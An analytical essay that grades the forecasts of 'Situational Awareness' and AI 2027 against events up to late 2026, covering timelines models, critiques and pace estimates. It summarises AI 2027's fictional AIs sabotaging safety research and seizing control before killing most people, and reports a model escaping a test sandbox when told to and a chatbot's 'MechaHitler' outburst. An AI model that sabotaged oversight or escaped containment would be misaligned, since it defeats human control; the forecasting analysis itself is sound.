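| Effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year | To the end of 2027 | On track | Unsettled |
| A large company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | None | Late |
| The largest cluster has about a million top Nvidia chips of 2024, or their equivalent, and uses about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | None | Close on power |
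| The world invests about $500 billion a year in AI, then over $1 trillion | 2026, then 2027 | On track (exceeded) | Ahead of the 2026 figure |
| Open models fade and trail by a couple of years | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| AGI | 2027 | Open | Open |
| The US government runs an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open |
| AI research by AIs sets off an intelligence explosion | Under way by 2028 or 2029 | Pending | Pending |
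| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Pending | Pending |
| A trillion-dollar cluster uses over 20% of US electricity production | About 2030 | None | Pending |

The PDF of "Situational Awareness" predicts that models will outpace "college graduates", while the version on Aschenbrenner's website says "many college graduates", which is much easier to satisfy.

An earlier evaluation, by Jamie Harris in March 2026, covered the essay's claims more broadly. Harris singled out revenue as the clearest miss, with $60 billion as the most generous figure available. Edison instead named open models as the clearest miss and gave revenue no grade, although the scorecard says that it was well behind. Harris judged too early. Doubling every six months from $10 billion in early 2025 gives only about $45 billion by March 2026, so a company that really had $60 billion would have been ahead of schedule. But Edison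 was too lenient, because the scorecard's own definition made the revenue claim wrong once mid-2026 had passed. (Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, in its securities filing, came to about $68 billion a year.)

Edison has the better case on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help AI companies guard their secrets, and expected those secrets to keep open models a couple of years behind. Edison put the actual gap at three to six months. When a commenter replied that the leading companies still had a real advantage, Edison conceded that the verdict was closer than "clear miss" suggested. But the best open models were still only months behind in December. A rival who can download a nearly equal model within months loses little time, and the essay's argument for secrecy requires a longer delay.

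Edison discloses that AI probably generated more than 30% of the scorecard's text and that Anthropic's Claude helped to gather the evidence. Harris also relied on Claude for the analysis, so agreement between the two evaluations counts for less than agreement between two independent reviewers. Several of Edison's facts are wrong or were out of date:

- The scorecard gives 2040 as the median date in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey's median was 2047.
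- It puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $19–20 billion. The newsletter *Tracking the Singularity* had already reported more than $40 billion in May.
- It places superintelligence in the 2030s, while the essay promises it by 2030.
- Its "on track" for effective compute rests on an audit by Nathan Delisle from June 2025, which was a year old by then. Delisle found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the line.

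None of these errors changes a grade, though the last one leaves the verdict on effective compute with little recent evidence behind it.

Evidence from later in 2026 supports the infrastructure claims. Epoch AI's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates the largest operating site at 946 megawatts. *Fortune* reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Some of that money is not for AI, but the essay's figure for the whole world was $500 billion.

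The deadline for the AGI claim is about thirteen months away. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours about half the time, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Edison plans to grade the claim wrong in January 2028 if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. AI may well have met that standard already, but Aschenbrenner set a much higher one, because his AGI has to do all of that work.

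"Situational Awareness" predicts a government project, "The Project", in which the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. The announcement fits the prediction that security officials would become involved, but the force is a task force, and the companies are still competing.

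### The forecast as an investment

Aschenbrenner announced the series by writing, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. An undated Longterm Wiki entry puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. In the essay, he wrote that he had bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023 and that its shares were still far too cheap.

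Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a reason to want people to believe the forecast. Belief attracts clients and can raise the price of what the fund already owns. Investing also exposes him to losses if he is wrong, which few forecasters risk. But a bet on chips and power stations pays off if spending keeps rising, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027. In late 2023 the chipmaker AMD forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. Aschenbrenner took this to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending, close to his own estimate, and added that AMD surely believed in AGI much less than he did. The investment boom therefore does little to show that he was right about AGI, because people who did not share his timeline had predicted it too.

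## How AI 2027 was written and modelled

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, ten months after "Situational Awareness". It tells a story period by period, as Kokotajlo's 2021 post did, and adds numerical forecasts like Aschenbrenner's. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own judgement in early 2024, not from those forecasts. The authors built their models of timelines and takeoff later, mainly to explain their reasoning.

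### The story and its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues did not want to single out a real company, so they invented OpenBrain, an American AI developer three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's agents develop from unreliable assistants into useful programmers. Early in 2027, China steals the weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) of OpenBrain's best model. By March, OpenBrain's AI can do all of the company's coding. By August it outperforms the best human researchers, and by December it is superintelligent.

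Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In the ending the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing. Its AIs build successors that share their goals instead of the company's, people gradually hand the AIs control of nearly everything, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design that works. Humanity survives, but according to Astral Codex Ten, power in such a world would probably lie with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials.

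### How the authors worked

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a type of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

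The AI 2027 team says it was not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second to show how things might go well, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. For a while they tried to write a happy ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a few months. They gave up because they could not find a believable way for the US and China to allow such a long pause. Writing the scenario usefully exposed this difficulty, though it may reflect the team's limited imagination as much as real diplomatic constraints.

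Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AIs' goals and security. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits them with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. This is fair for some of the supplements. The team finished most of the computing forecast early and used its numbers directly in the story. For the AIs' goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely. But it finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing of the milestones, but the dates otherwise mostly stayed the same.

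When the project began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. Lifland remembers two intuitions behind that date, neither of which involved a simulation. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long projects, and that developers had barely begun to train it on those. He also could not think of a benchmark on which the trend had AI reaching the top score after 2027.

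### The timelines model: extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is defined as AI that the company could use to run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, on 5% of its computing power, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder does not have to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

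Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It needs a starting point, a finishing point, a doubling time and a shape for the curve:

- **Start.** In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
- **Finish.** Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of full-time work. Lifland chose ten years. He thought that six months would be enough on real work, but METR's tasks come with clearer goals and feedback than real projects do, and METR's human testers were not the best in the world.
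- **Doubling time.** They used 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months that METR had measured for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it had measured since 2024.
- **Shape.** Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

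The choice of shape matters a great deal, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes 4 months. If growth is exponential, n doublings take 4n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from one hour | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
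|---|---|---|---|
| One work week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 21 months | 17 months |
| One work month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| Ten work years | 14.3 | 57 months | 31 months |
| A thousand work years | 20.9 | 84 months | 36 months |

For any number of doublings n, 0.9ⁿ is above zero, so the total is always less than 40 months. Every finite horizon, even a billion years, is therefore reached within 40 months of the start.

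With the model's starting values, exponential growth reaches Jurkovic's finishing point in about 45 months and Lifland's in about 73. Superexponential growth reaches them in about 29 and 37 months. The two forecasters' estimates of how capable a superhuman coder must be differ by a factor of 80, but with superexponential growth their finishing points are only eight months apart.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration for a few reasons. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, while going from a one-day task to a two-day task may require more. METR's recent data also showed faster growth, although they covered few models. Lifland made another argument on AXRP: AI that beats people at tasks of every length will have no finite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. This seems reasonable, but forecasters can't use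 it to work out when the curve will bend or how sharply.

The model then adds about 4 months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models than the ones they release. Finally, it shortens the wait because AI speeds up AI research. It measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, and the pace rises as superhuman coders get closer. When they arrive, they make progress in algorithms 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's estimate and 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's. Algorithms account for only half of all progress in the model. The other half comes from computing power, which gets no boost, so overall progress speeds up about half as much.

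A computer repeats this calculation thousands of times, each time drawing most of the inputs at random from lopsided distributions that allow for a few very high values. This produces a spread of dates instead of a single one.

### The timelines model: saturating a benchmark and crossing gaps

Lifland gave much more weight to a longer method called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research problems, and estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted. An S-shaped curve fitted to earlier scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

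An AI with that score would still not be able to do an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
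| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed and low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Because each estimate has a long tail of high values, the median total is larger than the sum of the medians. As in the first method, the model then shortens the total to allow for help from AI.

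FutureSearch expected the month-long projects sooner than the others did, but expected nearly everything after that to take longer. They differed most over work without tests. FutureSearch noted doubts that AI would soon plan as well as people without easily obtained feedback, and thought such work would require an AI to balance the unclear and changing wishes of many colleagues. AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts, but this worried FutureSearch less because it expected AI to be roughly level with people in this respect by that stage.

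The medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets, were as follows in April 2025.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | Not used |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

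With FutureSearch's inputs, the same model gave a date four or five years later. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch attributes its caution to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention, and says the scenario had seemed farfetched. In April 2026, it moved its date from 2032 to 2031.

The range of dates suggests that the model is best read as a careful way of working out the implications of a set of opinions, mostly about AI systems that did not exist yet. In their overall judgements, the forecasters all predicted later dates than those in their model results, so they did not fully trust the model themselves. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the supplement saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

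### The takeoff model's speed-up factors

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start with the arrival of the story's superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. They hold computing power for training fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. For each step, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

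| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time to the next milestone without AI help | Model's median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best human, but 30 times as fast and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
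| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, points out that the unaided times add up to well over a century. The speed-ups compress this into about a year. For example, a step that needs 19 years of unaided work would take nine months at 25 times human speed and less than a month at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, so it takes between three and four months.

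The evidence for the speed-ups is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 5 by guessing how much fast, cheap coding would help in several ways, such as concentrating computing power on the best project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. The guesses multiplied to 5.8, which they rounded down. Extending this method to the superhuman researcher gave 417, which they thought was too high.

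For the researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore started from polls in which AI researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The forecasters settled on 40% of normal speed and extrapolated that a thirtieth would leave 22%. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time, so research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). The forecasters multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share its blind spots, which left 26. A survey of five people from AI companies led to 24 after similar adjustments, so they chose 25. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because both use the 2.5, which comes from asking eight friends at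 OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Small changes to these guesses can have large effects. The 19-year figure assumes that an average AI researcher takes 10 years of human effort to build and that the superhuman one takes 5 more, so effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so effort must grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years. If the superhuman researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

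A common objection comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can speed up at most tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers can skip part of the job because they choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. This is a good reply in principle, but its strength depends on how much better than the best humans anyone can become at choosing experiments. Their main evidence on this is the same small survey and the high pay of top researchers.

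AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence, which may still be too narrow because the simulation treats the speed-up factors as known. FutureSearch again expected slower progress, with the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher taking 0.55 years instead of 0.3 and the next step taking a year instead of 0.3.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

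Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks of publication. In June, titotal (2025), a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, criticised the timelines model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objecting more to the impression that rigorous modelling supported the dates than to the dates themselves.

Criticism focused mainly on the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, around the end of 2028, even without any help from AI. For 2030, the formula gives a meaningless answer with an imaginary part. The 10% figure was a guess, entered as a single value with no uncertainty range.

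The date of infinity also does not depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the argument for it is stronger for long tasks. He is right, but the April model did not connect the two. In a large share of its runs, the choice of curve affected the result far more than anything METR had measured.

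titotal also showed how little the data could settle. METR had only eleven data points, and another accelerating curve fitted them about equally well while giving a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them.

A graph in the scenario, which Alexander and Kokotajlo also shared, had further problems. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out two early AI models that would have made the fit look worse. Its caption listed each doubling as 15% easier, while the forecasting model used 10%. Most seriously, no version of the forecasting model had produced the curve, yet Kokotajlo and Alexander had plotted new AI systems against it as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland then graphed actual simulation runs that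 reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

Another complaint was that the supplement describes fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the description was misleading.

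Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and made several concessions:

- The graph was not faithful to the model.
- One of their arguments for superexponential growth, about companies releasing models sooner after training, did not support it, and they would remove it.
- Even the "exponential" version of the model accelerates once AI starts to help with research, and they should have made this clear.
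- They should have explained that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement, and it might be better to drop RE-Bench altogether.

The AI 2027 team disagreed that the forecast was worthless. They argued that forecasters have to model important influences even without data on them, and that nobody had published a better model. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland added that even with no built-in acceleration, the rest of the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year.

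titotal ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The authors said they had not had time to look into this. In December 2025 they reported a bug in the same part of the code, which strengthened titotal's objection. The formula multiplied the whole speed of research when it should have multiplied only the part that AI added. In their example, the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug had made the model's median about nine months too early.

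Lifland had already revised both methods in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. His medians moved to February 2029 for the time-horizon method and March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps, mostly because the new version better accounted for diminishing returns to research. It still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a replacement model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April models had.

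Other readers disagreed about how much the critique proved. *The practical value of flawed models* praises it, and its author had independently set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The critique's strongest point is that the simulations could not show that 2027 was likely, because the forecasters had built so much of the answer into their assumptions. But this is no reason to expect a much later date, and titotal declined to propose one.

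### What the authors meant by "2027"

When they published the scenario, its authors did not think superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. In a note added to the website that November, they wrote that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland was a little more cautious on AXRP, saying that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

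In April 2025, lead author Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts. Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 that February, largely because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. In his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying.

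Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. This was probably the most useful description anyone gave at the time, but it appeared in a blog post, while the website's front page called the scenario the authors' "best guess". People who read only the front page could hardly have known that the authors thought slower progress more likely. The title added to the confusion, because "2027" could refer to the automation of coding, AGI or superintelligence, all of which happen that year in the story. The takeoff model assumed the story's early date for automated coding, but even so, its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that real events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the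 scenario's pace.

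## AI 2027 compared with events

The figure of 70% to 90% is a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated it at about 65% in February 2026 and raised their estimate to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the August range, which depends on which measures are averaged. By early December, revenue and AI's hacking ability were ahead of the story, time horizons were behind it, and several predictions about society had failed.

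### From a pace to a date

The scenario appeared in April 2025, 21 months before its January 2027 chapter, in which OpenBrain's new model triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. If real events move at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, they would reach that point after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, in December 2027. At 0.75 times the pace, they would reach it after 28 months, in August 2027. The same calculation applies to the story's superintelligence, which arrives 32 months after publication.

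| Pace | The story's January 2027 | The story's December 2027 (superintelligence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 1 | January 2027 | December 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo made a further adjustment after the division, because they expected growth in training computation and research staff to slow down. In their newer model, this slowdown delayed the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

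*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, found that AI had nearly reached the scenario's August 2025 benchmark scores by late September. In the discussion below it, the writer counted this as taking five months instead of four, called it 25% slower, and moved the January 2027 events to June. The June date assumes that events take 25% longer, which is a pace of 0.8. If "25% slower" instead means a pace of 0.75, events take 33% longer and the date moves to August.

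### The numerical predictions

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | Between the curves' implications | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
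| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Computing power | Several figures | Mostly as predicted | Near 1 |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.5 times by early 2026 | Well below that | 0.17 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but the score had risen by only 2.5 points by the predicted date. It reached 81% by the end of the year. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported scores of 80% and 82% for two Claude models by September, but those scores came from making several attempts in parallel and choosing among the answers. One commenter calculated that even with those scores, the rise was 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3.

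AI 2027 was more accurate about OSWorld, a test of using a computer for everyday tasks. It predicted a score of 65% for mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% in late September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% in early October, which matches a skilled person's score. By then, a corrected version had replaced the original test. One older model scored 8 points higher on the new version and another scored 7 points lower, so it is impossible to say exactly how late the predicted result came.

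The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph that titotal criticised was faulty. METR's measurements grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, which is the fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025. The measurements grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and this is the fairer grade for what the model implied.

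More recent measurements are less favourable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The run graded 1.04 has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Since an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, the public models are well short of this. At the current rate, even their 50% horizon would take nearly eight more months to reach 120 hours. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, and the companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be smaller.

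METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked AI models to design evaluations and found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scenario describes a similar weakness in January 2027, when OpenBrain's model is almost as good as the best human experts at running experiments but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing them. METR's finding therefore doesn't contradict the scenario, although a scientist who never designed a useful evaluation would probably rank below that level.

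AI 2027 was most clearly too low on revenue. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, takes in $35 billion during 2026 and reaches an annual rate of $55 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Growth rates in the filing behind that report imply about $33 billion for the first nine months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal, and had hardly changed in two months.

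AI company valuations initially lagged behind the scenario, then caught up by some measures. AI 2027 has OpenBrain worth $1 trillion by spring 2026. At that time, OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, while informal trading valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion.

Spending on computing power kept pace with the scenario. In AI 2027, the world's annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, though not all of it went on data centres. The largest single training run may not have kept pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains a public model with 10²⁷ operations in 2025 and builds data centres that could train one with ten times as many. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had trained a model with much more computing power than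 GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. They were very unsure because companies now publish so little about training.

Uplift got its very low grade because the authors decided, after publishing the scenario, that AI had been helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had thought. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the story. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose they had assumed an uplift of 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 by early 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Uplift would then have risen by 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 0.67. Measured from the original starting value of 1.2, it would have risen by only 0.05, a pace of 0.17.

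Kokotajlo thinks the self-assessment of AI 2027 was harsh, because uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, rose about as steeply as predicted from a lower start. He is right about the trend, but the takeoff in the scenario depends on the level of uplift, which was well below what the scenario predicted.

This grade has since changed more than any other. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the story. If they are right, the pace of uplift is now above 1. They relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Of all the measures, uplift matters most for the takeoff and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

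### Weighting the measures

The February grades covered 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 0.75, and the median is 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. They considered computing power less central to tracking AI progress than the other measures, and said that most of their uncertainty about timelines was about how capable AI would be with a given amount of computing power.

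This choice made the authors' own forecast look worse, so it is hard to accuse them of bias in their own favor. It also changes the projected date considerably. At 0.84, the events forecast for January 2027 would happen in May 2027, seven months earlier than at 0.65. The choice also gives uplift, which they had to estimate from surveys and intuition, as much weight as all seven predictions about computing power combined.

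In August the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. This is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it also removed the SWE-bench miss, so part of the rise from 0.65 may come from the change in measures. The largest error in the August grading was about public awareness. The authors had predicted that a survey would show AI becoming much more prominent in people's minds, but it showed no progress. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey, and later conceded that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves and perhaps should not have been in the average. Leaving it out would have raised the measured pace.

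The authors made several of these decisions after seeing the results. None looks unfair, but a critic could make equally defensible ones and get a date that differs by half a year.

### The story, period by period

Most of AI 2027 describes events without giving numbers. In February, its authors judged that most of the 2025 events were on pace. The grades below also cover 2026.

| Period | Claim | What happened | Grade |
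|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | They did, and few people used them | Right |
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents begin to change programming | They did | Right |
| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The authors estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| Late 2025 | Models could substantially help terrorists to make bioweapons | OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their biological risk levels | Right |
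| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the coding at AI companies | It did | Right |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | No public sign of it | Wrong |
| Mid-2026 | China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on one index | Close |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others | It has, on a small scale | Right |
| Late 2026 | The stock market rises 30% in the year | It did not | Wrong |
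| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No such protest took place | Wrong |
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department begins to contract directly with the leading company | Such contracts began in July 2025 | Right, but early |

The claims about mid-2025 were accurate in detail. OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 showed it booking a trip, much like the burrito order in the scenario. By September, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. But *AI 2027* made these predictions only a few months ahead, and some described things that were already true. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardened sceptic would have been much further off. The claims about early 2026 deserve more credit, because the chapter's title, "Coding Automation", described those months well.

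AI 2027 did not predict how close the race between AI companies would be, and this matters more than its other errors about 2025. In the scenario's happier ending, OpenBrain can pause for a few months partly because its American rivals are behind. A company with a lead of zero to two months would fall behind if it paused for that long.

The authors also predicted that in late 2025 no chatbot would go wrong unprompted as badly as Microsoft's Bing had in 2023. They left this prediction undecided because xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, partly at users' encouragement.

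AI became good at hacking about nine months earlier than in AI 2027. In the scenario, this ability is a side effect of training models to write code, and in January 2027 OpenBrain withholds a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers. FutureSearch points out that events in April 2026 closely resembled this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said the ability resulted from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. In one test, researchers told the model to try to escape from a restricted environment, and it did, then emailed one of them. But Anthropic published its findings, while in the scenario only a small group of insiders, officials and Chinese spies know what the model can do.

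The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was largely wrong. In it, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI research into one collective, builds it a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station, and sends more than 80% of new AI chips there. The authors admit that they are not China experts, but think they would probably have heard of this by August. Some of the background was more accurate. They still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. The chapter also describes chip smuggling, which certainly happens. In late November, AI Forecast Ledger carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had turned up in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, which the US has blacklisted.

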